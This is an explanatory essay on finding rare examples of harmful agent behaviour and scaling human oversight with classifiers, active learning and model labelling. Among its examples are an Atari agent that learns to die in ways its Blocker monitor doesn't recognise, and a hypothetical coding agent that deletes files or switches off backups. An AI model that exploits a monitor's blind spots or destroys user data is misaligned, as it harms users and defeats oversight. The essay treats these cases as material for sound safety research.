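The number of examples found also depends on luck. Someone who reviews 10,000 runs has a 37% chance of finding no harm at all, and needs to review about 30,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If reviewers overlook 30% of the harmful runs, as the radiologists did with rare cancers, a million reviews will produce 70 examples instead of 100.

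### Watching an agent and blocking its mistakes

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) made an early attempt to measure this human effort, using Atari games, in *Trial without Error*. They wanted an agent to learn by trial and error without ever causing a catastrophe, which they defined as an outcome the human supervisor considers unacceptable even at the start of training. For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher replaced its action with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty.

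Each block counted as a correction, and each action the person let through counted as an approval. The researchers trained a classifier, called the Blocker, on this record to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then replaced the person and supervised the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
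| Space Invaders | Shooting the agent's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

Without supervision, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Supervision cut the death rate in Road Runner fifty-fold, but ten million frames at the lower rate would still contain about a thousand deaths. The researchers had chosen simple catastrophes for the other two games, whereas the Road Runner character can die in many ways.

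An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker had failed. The agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of level 1 than by playing level 2, so it had an incentive to find deaths that the Blocker didn't recognise. After 16 million frames, it began waiting in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer, the Coyote. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Checking existing labels can therefore be a better use of time than searching for more examples.

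Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them, but the agent never entirely stopped causing them. In Pong, they traced this to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new experience overwrites what an agent learned earlier. A developer who has collected harmful examples should therefore keep using them throughout training.

### The cost of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the person's time with a simple formula:

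C = t × ρ × N

t is the time it takes to judge one observation, ρ (rho) is the number of observations per catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes needed to train the classifier. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. Multiplying them gives about 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

That figure was low because an untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had mostly learned to stay out, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that good, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching, for what they call "such a simple concept".

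In harder games, the agent may take a very long time to reach the danger. The researchers considered Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores many rooms and can die by walking off a ledge. An agent of that period might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. They estimated that watching that many frames would take a person at least a year, and concluded that their method would not scale to such games.

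As an agent gets safer, each new example of harm costs more to find. Saving the harmful sessions of older, less safe agents is an inexpensive precaution. A harmful deletion by last year's model still shows what the new one should avoid, although the new model may also fail in ways the old one didn't.

### Judging harms that never happened

The Blocker intervened only at the last moment, which doesn't work when the agent can't stop in time. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) simulated a puck that needed about a dozen steps to brake from full speed. The agent learned to predict the results of its actions, and before each move a program checked several predicted steps for danger. If the program found any, it chose a safer action while there was still time. This method led to far fewer catastrophes than last-moment blocking in tasks that required braking or turning early.

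The program's ability to look ahead also simplified the person's work, since they only had to label contact with the obstacle as unsafe, at about 0.1 seconds per label. Supervision lasted about three hours in the simpler tasks and five in those with a four-legged robot.

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) let people judge harms that had never happened. Their agent had to collect apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to stay safe. The researchers trained a program on recordings of these sessions to predict what the agent would see after each action, so it could generate videos of imagined runs, including falls.

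A contractor then watched short clips of these imagined runs and drew a curve rating how good or bad each moment was, a graded form of approval. The 700 curves took 10 hours, or about 51 seconds each, although the paper elsewhere gives about 90 seconds. For the last 200 curves, a program searched for imagined runs that the reward model scored especially high or low, which helped expose the reward model's mistakes.

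The resulting agent collected two of the three apples on average. Training it involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and most of those falls were accidents by the contractors while exploring. When the researchers removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the process, the new agent was about as safe as the first.

This approach replaces a search for harmful runs with 160 hours of safe demonstrations. It is worthwhile if the harm is too dangerous to allow even once, but it depends on a program that can predict what the harm would look like. With a coding agent, the developer can run the agent on a disposable copy of a computer, where its commands actually delete files, but nobody needs those files.

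### Starting the agent near danger

The simplest way to avoid waiting for a harm to occur by chance is to put the agent where the harm is likely. Xu and colleagues sometimes started their agent close to the obstacle. During human supervision, they also hid the penalty for hitting it, so that the agent wouldn't learn to avoid the obstacle before people had labelled enough collisions. Both measures lower ρ, usually the largest number in the formula.

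The developer of a coding agent could recreate the conditions in which GPT-5.6 deleted files. The agent would get full access to a disposable computer with its protections switched off, a folder of unfinished work, and a request to clean up. If one in 20 of these sessions ended in an unwanted deletion, finding 100 examples would take 2,000 reviews, or about 67 hours at two minutes each. A program could reduce the review time further by listing the files that disappeared in each session, so that people read only the sessions with deletions.

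Staged examples can teach the wrong lesson if they are too similar. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in an OpenAI system for detecting harmful text. The model could classify the phrase "all immigrants" by itself as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. If every staged deletion follows the words "clean the folder", a penalty function might similarly penalise any response to those words. The developer should include sessions in which the agent responds to the same request safely.

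### Paying people to provoke failures

People can also search for failures deliberately. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) worked with a language model that continued stories and a classifier meant to reject any continuation in which a character got hurt. They paid contractors to write passages that contained an injury but that the classifier scored as safe. The researchers then added these passages to the classifier's training data and had the contractors try again.

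Some contractors had a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. Clicking a word showed replacements, ordered by how much each would lower the score.

| Classifier | Time per failure without the tool | Time per failure with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the failures | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After training on the failures | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

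At these rates, finding 100 failures with the tool would take 22 hours against the original classifier and 43 hours against the retrained one. As with the Atari agent, each improvement made the next example take longer to find. A developer can therefore measure progress by tracking how long skilled people need to find another failure.

Random sampling could hardly measure that progress. The researchers collected 100,033 ordinary story passages, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The original classifier missed two of these, and later versions missed two or three. At ten seconds per passage, finding one such miss by random review would take about 139 hours. This figure exaggerates the contractors' advantage, because the classifier used a much stricter threshold in the random test than in the contractors' task, which made its misses rarer.

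Those figures also don't show whether training on provoked failures made the classifier safer in ordinary use. Its miss rate on the random passages did not improve, but it started with only two misses, so the test could not have shown much improvement. A developer who cares mainly about ordinary users should therefore include some harmful examples from ordinary sessions.

Contractors' submissions also need checking. The contractors were supposed to submit only passages they believed contained an injury, but separate labellers found injuries in 46% of the training passages written without the tool and 62% of those written with it. Both rates are still far above the 2.4% in ordinary passages. Against the better classifiers, contractors tended to submit borderline cases, while the researchers found more blatant failures by attacking the same models with different strategies. Hiring people who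 think differently may therefore uncover more failures than giving the same people extra hours.

### Letting a model choose what people review

When a developer already has millions of recorded sessions, a program can cheaply score them all and pick out the ones most worth reading, so people spend time only on those. In active learning, the model selects items for people to label, is trained on the labels, and then selects more.

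Markov and colleagues needed this because some harms were extremely rare in what OpenAI's users typed. Only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm, and 0.017% contained hateful threats. Their system selected items for labelling in three ways:

- at random, so that some of the data still reflected ordinary use;
- from items that the current model scored as probably harmful;
- from items with a score close to 0.5, where the model was least certain.

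The test started with 6,000 labelled examples from public sources. In each of three rounds, the model scored 500,000 items from real use and selected about 2,000 for people to label. A second run of the test used random selection instead.

| Type of harm | Share of random items | Share of selected items | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 times |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 times |
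| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 21 times |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10 times |

At these rates, finding 100 hateful threats would take about 15,000 labels instead of 333,000, or 41 hours instead of 926 at ten seconds per label. The exact increase for hateful threats is uncertain because the 0.03% rate is based on only about two examples in some 6,000 random items. But the increase was at least tenfold for all eight types of harm the researchers tracked.

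The model needs some examples before it can select anything. For types of harm missing from public datasets, OpenAI had GPT-3 write the first ones. Overall agreement with an auditor reveals little about annotators when harm is rare, so OpenAI also changed how it checked their work. For each type of harm, auditors checked ten items that annotators had labelled harmful, to find false alarms, and ten that the model rated as probably harmful, to find missed harms.

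Google later reported that a small number of carefully chosen expert labels could replace a very large number of ordinary ones in detecting unsafe advertisements. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) summarises the method. A language model first labels a large collection of advertisements. A clustering program then finds similar advertisements that received opposite labels, and experts judge them. The model learns from the experts' answers, and the cycle repeats until the model's agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, stops improving.

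In Google's experiments, about 250 to 450 expert labels, collected over five or six rounds, replaced about 100,000 labels from ordinary annotators. That is a reduction by a factor of roughly 220 to 400, far less than the 10,000 in the title. According to thenote.app's summary of the same title, the model's agreement with experts rose by as much as 65%. The experiments changed both which items were labelled and who labelled them, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from active learning and how much from better labels. Expert labels cost more, but even at 20 times the price of ordinary ones, 450 would cost less than a tenth as much as 100,000 ordinary labels.

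### When the search starts in the wrong place

Active learning tends to find more examples like the ones the developer already has. If the starting examples cover only one form of a harm, the model may confidently classify the other forms as harmless and never select them for labeling. In October 2026, Silcock and Löwe tested this in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* with hate speech directed at religious groups, which made up 1.34% of a collection of social media comments.

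The researchers gave each method 50 examples of hate speech, all directed at Muslims, and 50 other comments. Each method then selected 1,000 more comments for labelling, in ten rounds of 100. The researchers measured how much hate speech the trained classifier recognised in new comments, including hate speech against Jews, Christians and other groups missing from the starting examples. They repeated each test 25 times.

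| How the method selected comments | Hate speech recognised, groups left out at the start | Hate speech recognised, Muslims |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to a score of 0.5 (uncertainty sampling) | 2% | 10% |
| At random | 17% | 49% |
| Least like anything already labelled (discriminative active learning) | 55% | 53% |

Uncertainty sampling did worse than choosing at random. Silcock and Löwe explain that a classifier trained on one kind of hate speech confidently labels other kinds harmless. If it gives an antisemitic comment a score of 0.01, uncertainty sampling will miss the comment because it selects scores near 0.5. With a coding agent, a search that starts from examples of deleted folders could miss leaked passwords in the same way.

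This can't be the whole explanation, though. Uncertainty sampling selected 69 examples of religious hate speech, and about 27 of them (39%) concerned the missing groups. Random sampling would find only about eight such examples on average. The final classifier also recognised only 10% of hate speech against Muslims, despite starting with 50 examples. It seems to have become less likely to flag any comment, perhaps because it had trained on so many borderline comments that turned out not to belong to the category. A developer who only wants examples to show annotators might therefore still do better with uncertainty sampling than with random review.

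Discriminative active learning was much better at finding the missing groups. It trains a second classifier to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones, then selects the comments this classifier rates most likely to be unlabelled, so the selection doesn't depend on the first classifier's predictions of harm. Of the 101 examples of religious hate speech it found, 94 concerned groups left out at the start.

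Even so, with every method, more than four in five comments flagged by the final classifier were outside the category. Such a classifier can help choose which comments people read, but an agent that refused to do whatever it flagged would refuse many harmless actions.

The best method also depends on the harm. Silcock and Löwe repeated the test with news articles, leaving sports out of the starting examples. Every active learning method recovered 86% to 91% of the sports articles, compared with 56% for random sampling. The rest were apparently easy to recognise once a method had found a few.

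*Positive-First Most Ambiguous* (Zaher, Buisson and Joly, 2026) reports the reverse ranking in a test with images. The test simulated a person searching for a rare category, such as a species of bird, starting with one example of it and five other images. After 250 more labels in one image collection, uncertainty sampling had found images from 90% of the visual clusters within the average category, while discriminative active learning had found images from only 10%, slightly fewer than random selection. Most images unlike the labelled ones were irrelevant. The paper's own method, which first selects images that only just count as probable matches, reached 95%.

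In that test, an existing image model had probably already placed similar pictures close together, so finding one example could lead to the next. That is less likely when a harm takes many unrelated forms. A developer can test whether the search still works by leaving a known kind of harm out of the starting examples. If a search that starts only with deleted folders also finds leaked passwords, it has some chance of finding other kinds of harm.

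### How many examples are enough

The number of examples an agent needs depends on how varied the harm is. In Pong, 120 catastrophes were enough because they all looked alike. In Road Runner, the first Blocker failed because of one unfamiliar way of dying. An agent may therefore learn more from 30 deletions that happen for different reasons than from 100 that all follow the same request.

The harmless sessions that reviewers read while looking for harmful ones are useful too. Developers sometimes discard most of them so that a classifier trains on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) tests the effect of keeping them, using probes, small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activity. With one to ten examples of the rare category, adding many ordinary examples worked better than keeping the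 numbers equal. Among the five best probes, the share of spam emails detected rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points.

With 50 to 150 examples of spam, the gain was only 1.5 points. When the probes were tested on text messages instead of emails, using more ordinary examples slightly reduced the share of spam detected. A developer with only a few harmful sessions should therefore keep the harmless ones but test the trained probe on sessions from a different source.

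### Harms nobody thought of

All the faster search methods require some idea of what to look for. A developer can start an agent near a vase only after realising that vases break, and contractors try to provoke the failures that their instructions describe. Active learning needs starting examples, which usually come from a keyword search or something similar. Silcock and Löwe point out that people can't correct the gaps in those examples directly, because they don't know what is missing. If they did, they could search for it.

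Suppose a coding agent switches off a nightly backup because it slows down the tests. No files are deleted, so a program that looks for deletions won't flag the session. A reviewer who has spent all week looking for deleted folders may also miss the command, much as the students who practised finding one letter got no better at finding another.

Reviewing random sessions doesn't depend on anyone's guess about the harm, but it provides weak evidence when the harm is rare. If reviewers find no harm in 3,000 random sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Reviewing those sessions at two minutes each takes 100 hours, and the result covers only harms that the reviewers would have recognised.

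Selecting sessions unlike any that people have already labelled is a reasonable compromise. Saunders and colleagues similarly suggested that in Montezuma's Revenge, the supervisor could rest while the agent stayed in familiar rooms and return when it was about to enter a new one. They warned that the program deciding when to call the supervisor must never overlook a new danger. Most unusual sessions are also harmless, as the image test showed, so this search can use up a small budget without finding any harmful ones.

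A developer could divide reviewing time between sessions that look harmful, sessions that look unfamiliar and sessions chosen at random. For the last two groups, reviewers need an open question, such as "Did the agent do anything the user would object to?", because a list of known harms would draw their attention away from new ones. User complaints can also reveal unanticipated harms without any search, but they come after the damage, and a user whose backups have stopped may not complain until a disk fails.

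## Using models to turn a few human judgments into many

Even after a long search, a developer may have only a hundred harmful sessions, and none that show harms that haven't happened yet. People can write a rule or label a small set of sessions, have a language model use the rule or labels to judge many more sessions or write new examples, and then check a sample of the results.

For the coding agent, the rule might be "Ask before doing anything that could cost the user data." The developer gives a model this rule and 100,000 recorded sessions, and the model labels each session as following or breaking the rule. The model can also generate requests that might lead an agent to break the rule, such as "free up some disk space", and write a better and a worse response to each. Reviewers read a few hundred of these labels and preference pairs. If the model has misapplied the rule, they reword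 the rule and run the model again. The developer then trains the agent on the results, as with human labels.

### Covering harms that have never happened

Suppose the recorded sessions include deleted folders, but no agent has ever switched off a user's backups. The rule still covers switching off backups, because the user could lose data without them. It also covers emptying a database or overwriting a colleague's work. A ranking covers only the sessions that someone ranked. A reward model trained on rankings of sessions with deleted folders might also penalise switching off backups, but its training data doesn't ensure this. To teach it about backups through rankings, someone would have to think of the problem, produce a session that contains it, and rank that session below another.

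The rule has to be worded broadly enough to cover stopping backups, which "Ask before deleting files" would not. The model also needs enough general knowledge to recognise that removing a scheduled job may stop backups.

A rule is also easier to change than a set of labels. If the developer decides that the agent may delete temporary files it created itself, someone can add a clause to the rule and run the model again, whereas people would have to review old human labels one by one. This matters in content moderation, where guidelines can change often. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that TikTok often revises its guidelines monthly and has to retrain annotators each time.

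### From ten principles to detailed policies

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a chatbot at Anthropic using about ten written principles instead of human labels of harm. Training on human feedback typically took tens of thousands of labels. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests that people had written to provoke harmful answers. For example, when asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers told the model to criticise and rewrite its answer, and the new version advised against the hacking. They repeated the criticism and rewriting several times per request, drawing a principle at random each time, and trained a model to imitate the rewritten answers.

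In the second stage, the newly trained model wrote two answers to each request, and a model chose the one that better fitted a principle. The researchers mixed these preference pairs with human judgments of helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and used it to train the chatbot.

Crowdworkers found this chatbot less harmful than earlier ones trained on human labels of harm, at a given level of helpfulness. Part of the reason was that earlier annotators had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, so chatbots trained on their labels often refused to engage. The crowdworkers in the new test were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which favoured the new method. Besides the ten principles, people also wrote many of the requests meant to provoke harmful answers and supplied all the helpfulness labels.

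Short principles leave a lot to the model's judgment, and developers have since used more detailed policies. In 2024, OpenAI introduced rule-based rewards, which split a policy into small points that a model can check, such as whether a refusal contains a judgmental remark. The results feed into the score used for reinforcement learning. Later that year, OpenAI published deliberative alignment, a method it used to teach models the text of its safety policies and train them to reason about the relevant passages before answering.

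Chen and colleagues' work at TikTok shows how detailed a model's instructions may need to be. TikTok's guidelines can run to tens of thousands of words. The researchers had a model apply them to videos, and TikTok used the resulting labels to train its smaller moderation models. The table shows how well different versions identified sexually suggestive videos. The last column is an estimate of the false alarm rate, because the researchers instead reported the share of flagged videos that broke the rules.

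| What the model used | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| The full guidelines | 78% | 1% |
| 17 separate rules, checked one at a time | 53% | 4% |
| The 17 rules and 96 examples | 35% | 8% |
| The rules, examples and extra tools, combined with a classifier trained on human labels | 25% | 10% |

When given only the full guidelines, the model missed more than three quarters of the harmful videos. Splitting the guidelines helped because the model tended to overlook details in long texts. Adding fewer than a hundred well-chosen examples then cut the remaining misses by about a third. The last row involves more human labelling than it appears to, because TikTok trained its classifiers on one to five million human-labelled videos, depending on the type of content.

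A developer could split the rule about data in the same way, asking whether the agent deleted anything it hadn't created, overwrote anyone's work, or changed the backups. A list of specific questions covers only the harms on it, so the developer could keep the original sentence as a final question to cover others.

### Cheap labels and rare harms

Model labels cost much less than human ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates $0.06 for a model to compare two summaries and $0.67 for a person, leaving out the cost of training annotators and setting up the model. But low prices don't help much if most of the "harmful" labels are wrong, which can easily happen when harm is rare.

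*HRLAIF* (2024) reports that human checkers found GPT-4 about 88% accurate at telling whether a chatbot's answers were harmful. If a model were 88% accurate on both harmful and harmless coding sessions, and one session in a thousand were harmful, it would flag about 121 of every 1,000 sessions, of which at most one would be harmful. Training an agent on these labels would teach it to avoid many harmless actions. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but even a 1% false alarm rate would produce about ten false alarms for every harmful session.

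The same model would still be useful for choosing which sessions people read. Reviewing 121 sessions at two minutes each takes about four hours. Since the model misses some harmful sessions, a reviewer would find a harmful session about every four and a half hours, compared with every 33 hours when reading at random.

### How much human guidance adds

Liu and colleagues measured what people contributed to the preference data for *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They took pairs with verified labels, relabelled them in several ways, and counted how often the new labels matched the verified ones.

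| Who labelled the pairs | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People alone, without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models and people together | 87% | 77% |
| Models and people together, with similar verified pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

These figures favour the combined methods. The people who produced the verified labels used search engines and language models themselves, and the examples in the last row came from the same verified collection. On subjective pairs, people and models together scored only one point higher in agreement than people alone, unless the models also received examples.

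The reward models trained on the data provide better evidence. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the small starting set did not improve the reward model. Liu and colleagues then spent eight rounds filtering and correcting data. The reward model's average score on several benchmarks reached 83 with human guidance, but levelled off at 74 to 75 when models did all the filtering and correcting.

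Most of the pairs concerned information or programming, so the averages are weak evidence about harm. On a separate test of choosing harmless answers, the final reward model scored 83%, compared with 57% for an earlier one of the same size. That test's labels came from GPT-4's ratings, which people then checked.

Annotators' judgments were also more useful when models helped them. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their choices raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. The score rose by 1.1 points when they also had a model's notes on what the user wanted, and by 3.2 when they could use search engines and AI tools to check facts and run code. Someone judging a coding session could similarly have a model explain an unfamiliar command first.

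### Sending the hard cases to people

If a model labels the easy cases well, people can spend their time on the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, developed a way to find preference pairs that a model has probably mislabelled. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on its labels. They then calculate, for each pair,

score of the answer GPT-4o preferred − score of the other answer

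A large positive gap means the label fits the pattern in the rest of the data and is probably right. If the gap is strongly negative, the program reverses the label without asking anyone. People label pairs from the range in between, where the label is doubtful. The researchers then train a new reward model for the next round, counting each human label several times so that the far more numerous model labels don't erase its influence.

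The tests used existing collections, with their human labels serving as the answers. For conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4o chose the same answer as people 74.7% of the time. With human labels for only 6% of the data, the reward model reached 89.6% on new pairs. The same number of randomly chosen human labels produced about a sixteenth of that gain, and five rounds without any human labels produced almost none. Choosing which pairs people label therefore mattered much more than simply having some human labels.

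*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) reports that other researchers have cut labelling costs by 50% to 96% by having people relabel only the items a model was least sure about. At TikTok, a similar arrangement reduced human labour by 85% for misleading promotions and 52% for clickbait, but only 27% for sexually suggestive videos. The labels were as accurate as those from people alone. When a model handles the clear cases, people also see less of the distressing material.

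The difficulty is knowing when the model is wrong. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small program to predict a moderation model's mistakes from the probabilities the model assigned to each answer and the confidence it stated. The model could also reply that the evidence was insufficient or that the policy didn't cover the case. For a coding agent, the first reply might mean that the log doesn't show what a script did, so someone has to investigate. The second might mean that the policy doesn't specify whether "tidy up" gives permission to delete, so the developer needs to clarify it.

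This method sent 16% to 26% of written items to people for review. The combined cost of reviews and mistakes was 29% to 71% lower than with the best simple confidence cut-off. Results for videos were mixed. With two of the nine models tested, the method cost more than accepting every label unchecked. The researchers estimated the costs themselves, and most of them work for Zefr, a content moderation company.

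Those costs greatly affect how many cases people need to see. If reviewers make no mistakes, a review pays for itself when

chance that the model is wrong × cost of an undetected mistake > cost of a review

Bachar and colleagues assumed that a review costs 64% as much as an undetected mistake, which makes a review worthwhile only if the model is more likely to be wrong than right. But if a review costs $1 and a wiped database costs $10,000, a person should review the agent's work whenever the chance of that mistake exceeds one in 10,000. Few models can estimate their own errors that precisely. Developers therefore can't assume that the savings from content moderation extend to severe harms, although they could still skip reviewing sessions in which the agent only read files.

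People should also judge the hard cases without seeing the model's label. *Double Triangle Annotation* describes an experiment in which annotators who saw a model's suggestion tended to defer to it and felt more confident, but worked no faster. The paper proposes showing people two conflicting labels instead, so they can't simply accept one suggestion.

### Where models and people disagree about harm

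Models may reach different conclusions from people even when both receive the same instructions. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model labels of hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Six crowdworkers and two language models judged whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively.

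The researchers trained classifiers on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316, and on nearly 25,000 labels from GPT-5.2, which cost about $28. The GPT-5.2 labels gave better results in three of the four types of classifier they tested. With only 3,800 labels from each source, the GPT-5.2 labels did about as well as the human ones.

Yet people confirmed only 61% of the comments that GPT-5.2 had labelled hostile. Not all of the remaining 39% were the model's mistakes, since the crowdworkers agreed only moderately with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43 to 0.49). But the model made a systematic error on comments about border control, labelling 49 percentage points more of them hostile than people did. Every other model and prompt tested also flagged these comments far too often, apparently reacting to words about borders in negative comments whatever the writer's position. Border control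 was a small topic, so the error had almost no effect on overall accuracy, and a developer looking only at the average would have missed it.

GPT-5.2 labelled 62% of comments about welfare and economic competition hostile when it had to give a single verdict, but 34% when it answered the two questions instead, almost the same as the human rate. Splitting the question had also helped people, who agreed poorly on a single verdict in an early trial.

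Models can also make more mistakes for some groups than for others. In TikTok's test, the labelling system wrongly flagged about 13% of harmless videos in the language group where it performed worst, compared with about 9% overall. The researchers warn that a model may mistake regional clothing or slang for a violation.

Classifiers trained on model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Those trained on GPT-5.2's labels were more than 90% confident in 11% to 30% of their mistakes, compared with 2% to 14% for those trained on human labels. A system that sends only uncertain cases to people will therefore catch fewer of these mistakes.

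### When a model repeats its mistakes

Adding more models doesn't solve the problem if they all miss the same things. Chen and colleagues found that a second or third model usually gave the same label as the first, so TikTok never lets models outvote people when labels conflict. Its labelling models also receive only 16 still frames from each video and a transcript instead of the audio, so they tend to miss fast movements and sounds other than speech. Similarly, models that review a coding agent's log will all miss a deletion that the log doesn't record.

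Comparing models from different developers can reveal some of their errors. On comments that rejected immigrants, GPT-5.2 labelled the same share hostile as people did, while Qwen3.5 labelled 36 percentage points more. Comparing the two models' labels would have revealed Qwen3.5's error, but not the mistake both made on border control.

Models may also apply a rule too literally. If the rule is "Ask before any action that cannot be undone", a model might approve switching off the backups because the agent can switch them back on, even though nobody can recover the backups missed in the meantime. At TikTok, the model had trouble applying a 26-word definition of one kind of exposed clothing, so the researchers wrote a version of nearly 1,000 words, with examples, for it to consult when it was unsure. Longer definitions reduced the miss rate from 35% to 32% but slightly increased false alarms.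 To improve a definition this way, someone first has to notice that it is causing trouble.

A misunderstanding also spreads further when a model does the labelling. If one annotator in 20 thinks that switching off backups is harmless, the other 19 will mostly outweigh that opinion, but a model that makes the same mistake will repeat it across all 100,000 sessions. Xu and colleagues' method may not find the mistake either, because it flags labels that conflict with the overall pattern, and these wrong labels would be consistent with it.

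But a consistent mistake is easier to correct than many scattered ones. Once a reviewer finds one mislabelled backup, the developer can clarify the rule and have the model relabel every session, which costs much less than having people do it. Models can also repair existing labels if people first give them reliable examples. When Liu and colleagues' reward models reversed a label, people agreed 92% of the time, compared with 60% for two earlier reward models combined.

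### What still needs human feedback

People have to decide what the rule should be. A model can work out whether deleting old drafts breaks a rule, but the developer has to decide whether a tidier folder is worth the risk. If users or annotators have different values, a model's confident label hides their disagreement without resolving it.

People also need to label the examples used to evaluate the model. Hakimi and colleagues reached this conclusion even though model labels produced better classifiers in most of their tests. A developer can estimate the model's miss rate the same way as an annotator's, by testing it on sessions known to be harmful, provided that the model never receives those sessions as examples.

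A random sample of the model's labels would include few or no harmful sessions, so reviewers should check the sessions labelled harmful separately from those labelled harmless. They should also include sessions from every type of task, so that they don't miss a problem like the border-control comments by looking only at an average.

If the rule doesn't cover a new kind of harm, someone still has to recognise the first example. A short critique of that example is especially useful because the developer can add it to the policy and have the model search the old sessions for similar cases. If a user reports that an agent emailed a private file to the wrong person, the critique might be "Check the recipient before sending anything private", and the model can then search all 100,000 sessions for cases where an agent failed to do that.

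## Dividing a fixed budget among the kinds

A critique that a model can apply to 100,000 sessions may be worth far more than an hour of clicking "yes" and "no", but a developer has to compare the two before paying for either. A simple piece of bookkeeping puts them on the same scale:

cost per useful lesson = (search time + judging time) × wage × judgments per item ÷ share of labels that are both correct and new

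This arithmetic is only for planning and isn't based on a published law. A label counts as new if the agent learns something from it that it didn't learn from earlier labels. The agent would learn little from a hundredth label on a deletion that followed the words "clean the folder".

Suppose a reviewer who earns $40 an hour needs two hours to find a harmful session and three minutes to correct it, and 80% of the corrections are both right and new. Each useful lesson then costs 2.05 × $40 ÷ 0.8, or about $103. Replacing the correction with a ten-second verdict saves about $2 per lesson. If many of the corrections are near-copies of one another, so that only 40% are both right and new, the cost doubles.

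When several people judge an item that one person found, the developer should multiply only the judging time by the number of judgments, because the search happens once.

### Demonstrations or preference pairs

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied how to split annotation money between demonstrations and preference pairs for language models on four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems. Budgets ran from 100 to 20,000 examples, and demonstrations made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each. The models first imitated the demonstrations, then trained on the preference pairs.

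With fewer than about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, it was better to collect more preference pairs, often about three for every demonstration. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did about as well as 20,000 examples with 75% demonstrations.

Skipping demonstrations entirely made the results worse, especially in mathematics. Before training, the model often answered a problem with a single word or phrase. Training on preference pairs penalises a model for moving far from its starting behaviour, so the model was slow to learn to show its working. Training on demonstrations first, with less than 10% of the budget, improved the results by 15% to 20%.

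If a coding agent never asks before deleting a folder, even after this kind of general training, none of its own sessions will show the safe behaviour, and people who rank those sessions can't reward it. A few demonstrations of asking would give them safe behaviour to reward.

These comparisons counted examples, as if a demonstration and a preference pair cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues cite prices for human work of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per preference judgment. They also simulated demonstration prices from one-fifth to ten times the price of a preference pair. At most of these prices, the best plan was still some demonstrations followed by mostly preference pairs. The human prices are for short texts, though, and demonstrating a whole programming job could cost hundreds of times more.

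The exact split may not matter much. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, repeated the exercise with models of up to 14 billion parameters. For most tasks, splits across 55% to 75% of the possible range came within 10% of the best result. In mathematics, this near-best range generally widened as demonstrations became more expensive.

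Wang and colleagues recommend choosing a split by testing five on the smallest model in a family and taking the middle of the near-best range. On larger models, the chosen split came within 5% of the best result in 94% of cases. The trial saves computing time but not annotation, because testing both extremes at the full budget requires a full budget of demonstrations and a full budget of preference pairs. A developer would therefore need existing or model-written data. The researchers also excluded budgets below 5,000 examples because the results were erratic, and a developer with a few dozen harmful sessions has far fewer.

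### Human or model-written pairs

Who writes and judges the pairs can affect the cost more than how the budget is split. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, priced human preference pairs at $1.30 and model-written ones at 1 to 2 cents, then trained models on equal dollar amounts of each. Most of the improvement from model-written pairs came within the first few hundred dollars. Human pairs became competitive on helpfulness only at $13,000, where they beat the best model-written data for two of the three models. They never caught up on summaries. Another model judged the results, but it agreed with two human checkers about as often as the checkers agreed with each other.

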